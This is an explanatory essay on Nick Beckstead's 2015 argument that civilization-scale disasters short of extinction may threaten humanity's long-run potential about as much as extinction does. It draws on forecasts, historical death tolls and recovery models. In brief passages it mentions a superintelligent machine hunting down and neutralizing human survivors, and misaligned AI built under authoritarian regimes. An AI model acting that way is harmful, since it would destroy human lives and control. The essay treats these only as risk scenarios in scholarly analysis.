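# Nick Beckstead's 2015 post on the long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks

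## The question the post answers

On 13 August 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead published *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The post is about how to rank very large disasters. A few conceivable disasters would kill everyone. Others, most of them far more likely, would kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but not everyone. Beckstead accepted the view that how humanity's distant future turns out matters most, but he rejected the argument that, because survivors can rebuild, only extinction deserves much effort. He allowed a possible exception for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

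Beckstead worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs, was later called Open Philanthropy, and is now Coefficient Giving. He had written his doctoral dissertation on the moral importance of the far future. GiveWell had also commissioned him to study disaster shelters, according to his colleague Alexander Berger's 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*.

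By the time Beckstead wrote, Open Philanthropy had already chosen its priorities. In March 2015 it put biosecurity first, which meant defence against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Its staff thought these threats were the most likely source of a massive disruption to civilization, except possibly AI. Governments spent a lot on the problem and foundations very little, so a philanthropist might influence how public money was used. Some preparations would help against natural pandemics now and engineered ones later. The field was complicated enough to need a specialist, and hiring one full-time was the top priority.

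Four areas came next. In each, the staff saw a substantial threat within the century and useful work that nobody was funding, but no good case yet for a full-time effort:

- Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, had few researchers and few organizations to fund.
- AI looked highly important after a conference at which many experts agreed that preparatory research was worth doing. Elon Musk had then committed $10 million, and it was unclear what gaps that left.
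- Geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids, were still under investigation because experts disagreed about the harm.
- Work that cuts across risks included food security, forecasting and the governance of new technologies.

This list would look odd to someone who cared only about extinction. The day after the post appeared, Beckstead wrote in a comment on the GiveWell page that there is essentially no risk of a geomagnetic storm causing extinction. This raises the question of why anyone should study geomagnetic storms if the distant future is what counts.

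### Counting deaths instead of consequences

The usual terms make that question hard to ask because people use them differently. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risk" for a risk bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse. Berger gave examples ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilization or extinction. Others in the field used the term for mass death short of extinction. Many people used "existential risk" loosely to mean extinction, but the formal definition, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, also includes any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development.

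Under the formal definition, whether a pandemic that kills two billion people is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors and their descendants manage to do, perhaps over centuries. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) encounters the same problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If a catastrophe counts as existential only when it destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be sure at the time whether one has happened. But a definition limited to extinction leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns.

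Beckstead therefore sorted events by how many people they kill. A level 1 event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A level 2 event is one that ends in human extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. He admitted that some events fit neither category neatly. Level 1 is also very wide, since it includes events that kill 4% of humanity and events that kill 99%. Neither definition settles whether a level 1 event is an existential catastrophe, which is what he wanted to find out.

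He then distinguished two rules that a broadly utilitarian donor (one who judges actions by their effect on total welfare) might follow. The simpler rule is "minimize expected deaths." The other is "maximize long-term potential," under which the donor tries to avoid reducing the value civilization could eventually achieve if its development goes well.

The two rules can lead to different priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk has a 1% chance of killing a billion people and another has a 0.01% chance of killing all 7 billion. The expected deaths are 10 million and 700,000, so a donor who minimizes deaths works on the first risk. A donor who maximizes long-term potential must also consider what happens afterwards. If the survivors are certain to rebuild an equally good civilization, a billion deaths have almost no effect on the distant future, and this donor focuses almost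 entirely on the small chance of extinction. Beckstead used this second rule throughout.

### The view he opposed

The opposing view is that the value of the very long-term future outweighs every other moral consideration, and that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects about the same as before. Beckstead associated this view with two research organizations, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and with some people in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

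The first part comes mainly from Bostrom's work. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a critic, goes through one of Bostrom's calculations. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom considered these assumptions conservative because they leave out any settlement of space. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, he had concluded that a utilitarian can reduce everything to the rule "Minimize existential risk!"

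That slogan doesn't single out extinction, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent collapse. Focusing on extinction alone requires the further assumption that collapse wouldn't be permanent. Beckstead cites Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had since joined GiveWell, as someone who thinks along these lines. In the quoted passage, Muehlhauser calls humans "smart and adaptable" and expects enough of them to survive nuclear war, engineered viruses or a supervolcano, for instance in bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. He thinks a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors and neutralize them, which makes AI more likely than other dangers to cause a full existential catastrophe instead of "a merely billions dead catastrophe".

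Muehlhauser's passage is only about the species surviving, but the argument also depends on recovery, meaning a return to roughly today's level of technology. A few thousand people leaving a bunker might not manage that. Even if they did, their descendants might have worse values and institutions than people have now.

Beckstead named the two resulting strategies. Under a level 2 focus, people who want to maximize long-term potential should work almost exclusively on extinction events. Under a dual focus, which he defended, they should work on both levels, because the threat that level 1 events pose to humanity's potential is not small by comparison. He fully accepted the first part of the opposing view and disputed the second only to a limited extent. He thought recovery was much more likely than not, but not so certain that the chance of failure could be ignored. The choice between the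 strategies depends on the share of humanity's long-run potential that would be lost, on average, if a level 1 event happened. This report calls that share the expected long-run loss, or *r*, since Beckstead gives it no name or symbol. A level 2 focus makes sense only if *r* is very close to zero or level 1 events are not much more likely than extinction.

In 2013 Beckstead proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's reasoning, and he restated it the next year in a post for the Global Priorities Project. Bostrom reasons from the enormous expected size of the future that maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most, and concludes that the best action is mainly the one that most reduces existential risk. Beckstead thought the last step was too narrow, because an action might also cause a trajectory change, a lasting difference in how good the future is. Preventing extinction is an extreme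 example, but a lasting shift in a society's values would count too. He concluded that the best action depends mainly on its expected effect on the whole trajectory. By that standard, a disaster could matter for the long-term future even if people survive it.

### Doubts about the part he granted

Because Beckstead assumes that the far future has overwhelming importance, his post gives no reason to believe it. Plenty of people don't.

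One objection comes from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On a person-affecting view, creating a person does that person no good, so the absence of 10<sup>16</sup> possible people is no great loss. In his dissertation, Beckstead tried to defend the importance of the far future without relying on total utilitarianism or any other particular theory of population. His 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project gives a shorter reply, based on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves many later centuries much worse off. The choice changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, so the people born later would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Depletion seems clearly wrong even though it makes nobody worse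 off than they would otherwise have been. If it is wrong, the quality of future lives matters even when our choices determine who lives them. Beckstead adds that improving the lives of *N* people is *N* times as important as improving one, so with enough future people the total importance becomes overwhelming.

He conceded that this reply might provide no reason to prevent extinction, since it concerns how well future people live, not whether they exist. That doesn't weaken the 2015 argument, because a person who is indifferent to extinction could still care a great deal about a catastrophe that leaves humanity alive under a permanent dictatorship.

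Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raised a different concern in *The moral value of the far future*, which GiveWell published in July 2014. He agreed that most of the good we do may come through its effects on future generations. He found no obvious flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, but gave it only limited weight because it was not "robust" and relied on specific predictions about the distant future, based on little more than speculation. He also argued that valuing the far future, however highly, does not settle where to give. In his view, people who took clear opportunities to do tangible good have a better record, even judged by their long-run effects, than people who acted on uncertain theories about the far future. He gave the steam engine as one example. The funder's own leadership had therefore not accepted the premise that Beckstead granted a year later.

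Christian Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the problem of prediction more closely. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run. Tarsney gives four reasons for pessimism about predicting those effects. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Complex systems can magnify tiny differences in their starting conditions. Hardly anyone in history is known to have correctly foreseen the effects of their choices centuries ahead. Besides forecasting correctly, a donor also has to make a difference that lasts.

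Tarsney built a model to see how much this matters. It compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending $1 million on public health, and it assumes that humanity will eventually settle other stars. In the version he published in 2023, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the long-term option has the higher expected value if the yearly chance of some later event wiping out its effect is below about 0.000135, a little over one in ten thousand. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs makes the case for the long-term option look strong, but on some plausible views of the world, most of that option's expected value then comes from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a separate dispute.

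Thorstad disputes the size of the numbers. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk of extinction has to fall to around two in a million per century and stay there. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Even that small chance of survival therefore requires a huge reduction in risk, most of it in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

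High risk also shortens the future there is to save. If the chance of extinction is *q* in every century, humanity can expect (1 − *q*)/*q* further centuries, which is only four when *q* is 20%. Thorstad applied this to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the most favourable of the estimate's three models, saving a year of life costs between $0.125 and $5. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 if total risk is 20% per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if, in addition, the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

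These figures depend on the risk staying high. If it soon drops to a permanently low level, as some longtermists expect, much of the value returns. Thorstad also models only extinction, so his figures are of little use for estimating *r*. One finding he reports helps Beckstead. Falling birth rates may leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. Some economists calculate that, in that case, wars and famines in the coming decades could change the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of extinction's effect. A smaller future weakens the case for giving the future overwhelming weight, but it may also narrow the gap between level 1 and level 2 events.

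Carl Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't need the disputed premise. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and get at least a 17% risk of an event that kills five billion people or more in the next hundred years. For an average American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. The cost-benefit analysis that governments already use would then justify far more spending on prevention than there is now, even if future generations counted for nothing. The estimates are rough, and the one for AI is the most speculative. But a dual focus needs little defence on this approach, because five billion deaths are more than half as bad as extinction when only present lives count.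 A level 2 focus is a serious alternative only for people who give the far future overwhelming weight, and they are the people Beckstead was addressing.

Beckstead listed three easier ways to reach his conclusion. Level 1 events are generally seen as more likely, so it may be easier to win broad support for preventing them. They may also be easier to think about and plan for. And anyone unsure that long-term potential is the right thing to maximize has a further reason to care about disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. He set these arguments aside and based the post on how level 1 events could affect the long-run future.

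## Why mass-death catastrophes may matter as much as extinction

Beckstead's case for a dual focus is that level 1 events are much more likely than level 2 events, with AI as the possible exception, and that civilization might not fully recover from a level 1 event. He concluded that the total threat to humanity's future from level 1 events is "in the same rough ballpark" as the threat from extinction.

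He put no numbers on this, but the arithmetic is short. Extinction destroys all of humanity's long-run potential, so the expected loss from level 2 events is simply their probability. The expected loss from level 1 events is their probability multiplied by *r*, the share of that potential lost on average when one happens. The two losses are equal when

P(level 1) × *r* = P(level 2)

so the break-even value of *r* is P(level 2) / P(level 1).

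Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a level 1 event this century is 5% and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. The break-even *r* is then 0.1 / 5, or 2%. If *r* is higher than that, level 1 events would be the larger threat. An *r* of 2% could mean a 2% chance that civilization never recovers, or a 20% chance that it recovers but ends up a tenth less valuable than it would have been.

If "same ballpark" means within a factor of ten, any *r* from 0.2% to 20% meets the standard in this example. That makes the conclusion easier to defend than a claim of equality, but also weaker. If *r* is 0.2%, extinction is still ten times the threat, and a donor with equally good opportunities to reduce either risk would put extinction first. These figures are also totals, so they don't show how much good the next dollar would do, which depends partly on how neglected each problem is.

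### How much likelier is mass death?

Beckstead thought the first premise was clearly true for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and geoengineering. A pandemic, natural or engineered, is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions than to kill everyone. A nuclear war that wrecks global civilization is much more likely than one whose nuclear winter (years of cold and crop failure caused by smoke from burning cities) kills everyone. Climate change might cause extinction "for unknown reasons", and geoengineering might too, but extreme disruption seemed far more likely from either.

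Later scholarship mostly agrees. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) found no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. One modelling team they cite estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, while another expects much less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider direct extinction unlikely either way. They report more disagreement about climate change. Some authors put the direct risk of extinction very low, and others reply that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored".

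The most useful numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters up to 2100. They had incentives to persuade one another, but four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

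The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, about 800 million people today, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table shows each group's median forecasts. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the pandemic figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the AI figures from Hadshar. The overall totals are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Catastrophes include extinction, so the break-even *r* is the extinction figure divided by the difference between the catastrophe and extinction figures.

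| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe / extinction | Break-even *r* | Experts: catastrophe / extinction | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 1% / 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.85% / 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% / 0.01% | 1.3% | 3% / 1% | 50% |
| Nuclear war | 4% / 0.074% | 1.9% | 8% / 0.55% | 7.4% |
| AI | 2.13% / 0.38% | 22% | 12% / 3% | 33% |
| Any cause | 9% / 1% | 12.5% | 20% / 6% | 43% |

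The first premise is well supported for natural pandemics and nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe with survivors was about 50 times as likely as nuclear extinction, and experts thought it was about 14 times as likely. For AI, superforecasters put the ratio at only about five to one and experts at about three to one, which fits Beckstead's treatment of AI as a possible exception.

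Engineered pandemics are a harder case for this argument. Beckstead wrote in a comment on the GiveWell post that he would "strongly guess" the level 1 risk was substantially greater than the level 2 risk. Superforecasters agreed, putting it about 80 times higher. But by the experts' median estimates, mass death with survivors is only twice as likely as extinction. The two threats would then matter equally only if *r* were 50%, which is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's view that recovery is the likelier outcome. An *r* of 5% would still put them within a factor of ten. Only seven biorisk experts answered that survey, so their median could easily have been different.

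The tournament has no such pair of figures for climate change or geoengineering. In 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. They gave 1% for a climate disaster and 22% for an AI catastrophe. The Metaculus figure for a nuclear catastrophe was 5% in late 2024. If 95% deaths count as extinction, the break-even values are about 1% for climate, 28% for AI and 5% for nuclear. Geoengineering is the only one of these risks that still has to be assessed mainly on Beckstead's judgement.

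These ratios may be unreliable because they depend heavily on very small extinction probabilities, which people estimate badly. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the extinction estimates by about six orders of magnitude, according to a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 10 of 161 participants put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero. On their estimates, any *r* above zero would make the survivable outcomes of nuclear war a bigger problem than extinction from it.

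Neither group's column is obviously preferable, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but skill at such short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The break-even values are probably accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, which is enough to separate natural pandemics from AI but not to settle the case of engineered pandemics.

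### Not knowing what causes progress

The second premise starts from how unusual recent history is. Incomes were low for most of the past and then rose steeply with the Industrial Revolution. Democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, women's equality and lower rates of violence emerged over roughly the same centuries. Beckstead knew of no comparable period, and he found no agreement about what had caused this one. He wanted to know why the Industrial Revolution happened at all, but most of the research he came across is about why it happened in Europe and not Asia.

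Two historians he interviewed gave different answers. David Christian, who studies history on the largest scales, thought some general features of industrialization, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. He pointed to Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific, which had little contact with one another but, in his view, developed along similar paths at different speeds. He warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability and might reject his.

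The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought Europe's Industrial Revolution needed a particular scientific culture, in which people ran experiments, questioned authority, looked for general laws of nature, and wanted to put what they learned to practical use. Without that culture, he argued, no country would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Economics, and Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) describes him as best known for showing how scientific insight and technical know-how together drove the growth of the Industrial Revolution.

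The Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026) includes an example of progress stopping. China had high literacy and a well-funded education system, yet almost none of the innovations in Joseph Needham's many volumes on Chinese science and technology date from after 1400. The Chinese even lost some skills, such as building the sophisticated clocks of the 11th century. This is good evidence that a literate and organized society can stop inventing things, but weaker evidence that a disaster can cause this, since the passage doesn't attribute the decline to one.

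Survivors of a catastrophe would probably industrialize again if Christian is right, but they might not if Mokyr is, at least if the scientific culture died too. Even Christian's view covers only very general features of technology, so a second industrial civilization might not be democratic or tolerant even if he is right. Beckstead guessed that there was even less agreement about whether social progress was inevitable.

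Beckstead compared humanity's position to that of someone who wants a sapling to become a great redwood but has hardly any experience with saplings and doesn't know how they work. If somebody cut off 40% of its branches, or left it without water for 20% longer than ever before, the carer would find it hard to be confident that it would grow as tall as it would have, even if they knew it would survive the immediate shock. Beckstead thought a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would put us in a similar position, because past disasters offer almost no precedent for one on that scale in the modern world.

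The analogy is a reason to doubt that a full recovery is certain. On the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war, the long-run threat from a survivable nuclear catastrophe is less than a tenth of the threat from nuclear extinction only if *r* is below about 0.2%. That means expecting the future to keep at least 99.8% of its value on average. Such confidence is hard to justify when we understand so little about what drives progress.

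But ignorance doesn't show how large *r* is. The carer might reasonably think the chance of lasting damage is one in three, or one in a thousand. With the same nuclear figures, an *r* of 10% makes survivable catastrophes about five times as threatening as extinction, while an *r* of 0.1% makes them about a nineteenth as threatening. Beckstead says he can see "no way to rule out" a lasting effect, but that would be true at either value. His conclusion holds only if *r* is reasonably large, so he also had to explain how a temporary disaster could do permanent damage.

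### From a disaster to a permanent loss

Beckstead described seven ways this could happen. The first three begin with science. He supposed that sustained progress needs enough scientists with tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside experts, and enough talented students to learn it from them. It also needs inventors who can turn discoveries into technologies, and institutions that support the work. Only a limited number of places are strong in innovative science, so a disaster that struck those places hardest could stall progress for decades or end scientific culture.

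A stall is risky because something else might go wrong before progress resumes. Natural disasters alone would rarely cause extinction in that time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, a stall of a thousand years would add about 0.1%, although modern civilization may be more fragile than our ancestors were. The greater danger comes from weapons that already exist, since people can use and spread a technology even if they can't invent new ones. Beckstead was especially worried about a stall that begins after someone has developed the next generation of biological weapons. An authoritarian regime might also take over while the world is weak and then use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

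Resource depletion works more slowly. During a long stall, people could burn nearly all the available fossil fuels before finding replacements, and climate change could build up over centuries without technology to deal with it. If civilization then declined further, later generations might find it much harder to industrialize again.

The third possibility is permanent stagnation, in which scientific culture never returns and humanity never develops some important technologies, such as those needed to settle space. How bad this is depends on how much of the future's value lies beyond Earth. On Bostrom's larger estimates of the future, nearly all of it does, so even a comfortable civilization that never left Earth would lose almost all of that value.

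The other four involve society and politics, and they could happen even if technology recovers completely. One is that culture could change for the worse. Some societies reinforce openness and equality, but others could reinforce quite different values, and a more global culture might make it easier for one set of values to dominate everywhere. People with those values could settle the stars and still waste most of the opportunity.

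If the disaster fell mainly on open societies, authoritarian states could become dominant. Beckstead imagined an authoritarian state with the kind of influence the United States had in 2015. Such a state could hold back science, which would pose all the same dangers as a stall in progress.

A severe enough catastrophe could also undo whatever conditions have made wars between states less common. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. A similar programme with better technology, in a more violent world, could lead to a later extinction event, and humanity might already be weakened when it came.

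The last is an irrevocable technological mistake. Beckstead thought a superintelligent AI with the wrong values was much more likely to come from less careful scientists working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than from highly capable scientists in open societies. He had the same worry about genetic enhancement and geoengineering. The disaster would lead to such a mistake by changing who makes a dangerous decision, perhaps many decades later.

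Beckstead assigned no probability to any of these routes and called the scientific ones very speculative. Each route requires a chain of events, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step. If there is a 10% chance that a level 1 event causes a long stall, and a 5% chance that the stall leads to an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened, that route contributes 0.5% to *r*. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a route can sound plausible and still contribute little. Several routes of that size would together exceed the superforecasters' break-even value for nuclear war, but would fall far short of the values for AI.

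### Could a catastrophe improve the long-run future?

Since *r* is an average over everything that might follow, it also includes any good long-run effects. If these were large enough, *r* would be negative. Beckstead had heard three arguments for such effects and replied briefly to each.

One argument is that a disaster could frighten society into preparing for something worse. Beckstead thought such warnings were too specific to do this. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when they argue for better biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. And a level 1 event would be an extremely harmful way to get better preparation against a level 2 event of the same type.

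Another argument is that modern civilization harms the environment, animals, equality and traditional cultures, so an interruption might be welcome. Beckstead thought progress was firmly positive on balance. He added that people could correct many of its faults with much less harm than a level 1 event would cause.

These remarks about price and cost are a little beside the point, because one can ask whether a catastrophe's long-run effects would be partly good without recommending it as a way of fixing civilization. His judgement that warnings don't generalize and that progress is good overall does bear on *r*.

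The third argument, which is harder to answer, is that a disaster might set back industry more than science and social progress, so humanity would reach dangerous technologies such as advanced AI later and with more maturity. Beckstead replied that preparing for such technologies decades ahead is difficult because people don't yet know what work they will need to do. Much of the preparation gets easier as the technology approaches, so extra decades at the start are worth less than they seem. The quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever the technology is, and he expected a catastrophe to lower that quality.

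Sören Mindermann, a reader, challenged two of these replies in the comments. He pointed out that the 1918 pandemic was not a failure of global coordination, whereas many future risks will depend on coordination. Countries might therefore learn a more general lesson from a disaster caused by their failure to cooperate. Beckstead doubted this because failures of coordination had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, and those wars had done little to help with climate change.

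Mindermann also argued that extra time might improve people and institutions. Someone who expects society to be unready when AI or molecular manufacturing arrives could see a level 1 event as the only path to a good outcome, since it might allow a few hundred years of social progress first. He called the assumption debatable and the best case fairly optimistic. Beckstead accepted that institutions might have longer to improve, but he saw no clear reason why a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress. His best guess was that civilization, on its current course, would be reasonably well prepared for the extinction risks ahead. He therefore thought a major change of course had more room to make things worse than better, and he was uneasy about "rocking the boat".

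Much of the disagreement depends on that guess. Someone who thinks humanity is badly unprepared for the dangerous technologies ahead would expect less to be lost from a change of course, and so has reason to choose a lower *r* than Beckstead did. They could still reject Mindermann's scenario, because a poorer and more violent world might prepare even less well.

### Hundreds of millions, or much of humanity?

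Level 1 events can kill as little as 4% of humanity, but in his summary and conclusion Beckstead also writes about events that kill "a substantial fraction of the world's population". Few readers would take that phrase to include 4%.

The difference matters because the argument is sound only if both premises are about the same events, and each premise is strongest for disasters of a different size. The first gets most of its support from smaller disasters, which are more likely. The second is most convincing for disasters that kill half or more of humanity, which could plausibly destroy the institutions that science and open societies depend on.

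The tournament's participants estimated the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity as well as the chance of one killing more than 10%. For engineered pathogens, Williams reports that superforecasters put these chances at 4% and 0.8%, while experts put them at 10.25% and 3%. Across both groups and both kinds of pathogen, pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity account for roughly 70 to 90% of the probability above the lower threshold. Using the lower threshold cuts the experts' break-even *r* for engineered pandemics from 50% to about 11%, but the milder events it adds should lower the true *r* too.

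A better calculation splits level 1 events by severity and gives each group its own *r*. The earlier illustration assumed a 5% chance of a level 1 event and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Suppose that 4.5 of those 5 percentage points are disasters that kill less than a quarter of humanity, with an *r* of 0.1%, and the other 0.5 are worse disasters, with an *r* of 10%. The expected losses are then 0.0045% and 0.05% of humanity's potential. Their sum is a little over half the expected loss from extinction, so Beckstead's "same ballpark" claim still holds. But more than nine-tenths of that sum comes from the rarer, more severe group. With these numbers, a donor who cares about the long-run future should worry far more about a pandemic that kills half of humanity than about one that kills 5%.

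## Whether civilization would recover

Beckstead supported his claim that history offers almost no precedent for a level 1 event with death tolls for four of the worst disasters on record, which he listed in his GiveWell post:

| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
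| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

These disasters mostly don't seem to have put progress at risk, but Beckstead found little reassurance in that. The Black Death came centuries before rapid progress began, so there was none to interrupt. The other three killed at most around 5% of humanity, and he thought the Second World War could have ended in a way that lastingly harmed social progress.

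His claim is more convincing for severe events than for mild ones. Beckstead defined level 1 by the number of deaths. The 1918 influenza killed three to five percent of the world's population, which would be 240 to 400 million people today, so an equally deadly pandemic would now count as a level 1 event. The world went through that pandemic and two world wars in just over thirty years, and science and incomes kept growing. This is some evidence that *r* is small for the mildest level 1 events.

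Colin Rust, a reader, pointed out in the comments that historians usually say the Black Death helped its survivors in Western Europe. Labour became scarce, so wages rose, serfdom faded and employers had more reason to use labour-saving tools. Beckstead replied that his point holds even if this is true, because the modern world may respond to such a shock quite differently. Rust agreed, and said he had only meant to clarify the example. The gains may also have been brief. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied how humanity might rebuild after a collapse, cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's finding that the gains disappeared within a century.

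Rust's other example, the First World War, is less encouraging. It killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and arguably caused or worsened both the influenza pandemic and the Second World War. If crises tend to cluster like this, we will underestimate the danger by looking at one disaster in isolation.

Beckstead's list also leaves out some disasters that may have done more lasting damage. High estimates of deaths from the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the thirteenth-century Mongol conquests reach about a quarter of the world's population, though such figures are very uncertain. The plague weakened the Eastern Roman Empire while it was reconquering Italy. In 1258 the Mongols sacked Baghdad, then a great centre of learning. This resembles the disaster Beckstead fears, one that hits innovative places hardest. According to Rodriguez, Song China had blast furnaces,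 movable type and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell.

Nobody knows whether Baghdad or Song China would otherwise have industrialized. Other regions carried on after each of these disasters, and one of them industrialized about five centuries later. A global catastrophe might not leave any region able to do the same.

### How long rebuilding might take

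In a separate study of collapse, Rodriguez considers whether people would survive long enough to rebuild. She thinks extinction within about a generation is "exceedingly unlikely" after a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and climate intact. She considers it fairly unlikely even if the disaster kills 99.99% of people (leaving about 800,000 survivors), ruins infrastructure and temporarily cools the climate.

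Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. A threat that hit every group at once, such as a long global winter, would make extinction more likely.

Her estimate of recovery, which she drafted in 2019 and 2020, starts from a very bad case in which the survivors' descendants lose industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because several societies invented it separately after the last glacial period.

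Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. She assumes that it had the same chance of starting each year. Her best guess for the average wait is 10,000 years from the start of farming, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. In her pessimistic version, Britain was lucky, and only one in ten reruns of history would have produced an industrial revolution so soon. The average wait is then 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

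She then estimates how much faster or slower a second attempt would be:

- Leftover machines and materials would help, while depleted natural resources would hurt. Together they multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5.
- Surviving knowledge, mostly in books, multiplies it by 1.1 to 2.
- Faster population growth, thanks to basic medicine and hygiene, multiplies it by 1.1 to 3.
- Surviving institutions and values multiply it by 5 to 10.
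- Hostility to technology after the disaster multiplies it by 0.9 to 1.

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing the average waits by these products gives roughly 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

The last step is to ask whether a natural disaster would wipe people out first. She uses the figure of 1 in 870,000 per year that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite. If recovery and extinction each have a fixed chance of happening every year, and the average wait for recovery is *T* years, then

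chance of recovering first = 870,000 / (870,000 + *T*)

This is 99.99% when *T* is 100 and about 96% when *T* is 33,000, close to the 97% she reports. She also tries a rate of 1 in 14,000, based only on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed. At that rate, the pessimistic case gives a probability of 32% to 93%, but the researchers who calculated the rate thought the true rate was almost certainly lower.

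Her main figures imply an *r* between 0.01% and 3% from failing to regain technology, even after a collapse this complete. Most of that range is below the 2% break-even value in the earlier illustration.

She is optimistic partly because the world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Survivors could also reach a lot of coal without advanced equipment. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. But societies have lost useful technologies before. People on one group of islands in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations, and after the Romans builders mostly lost the use of concrete until 1824.

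The calculation is less robust than its high percentages suggest, because the 33,000 years is an average wait rather than a worst case. At the slow end of her pessimistic range, recovery would take about 103,000 years even after the speed-up, and the chance of avoiding natural extinction for that long is about 89%.

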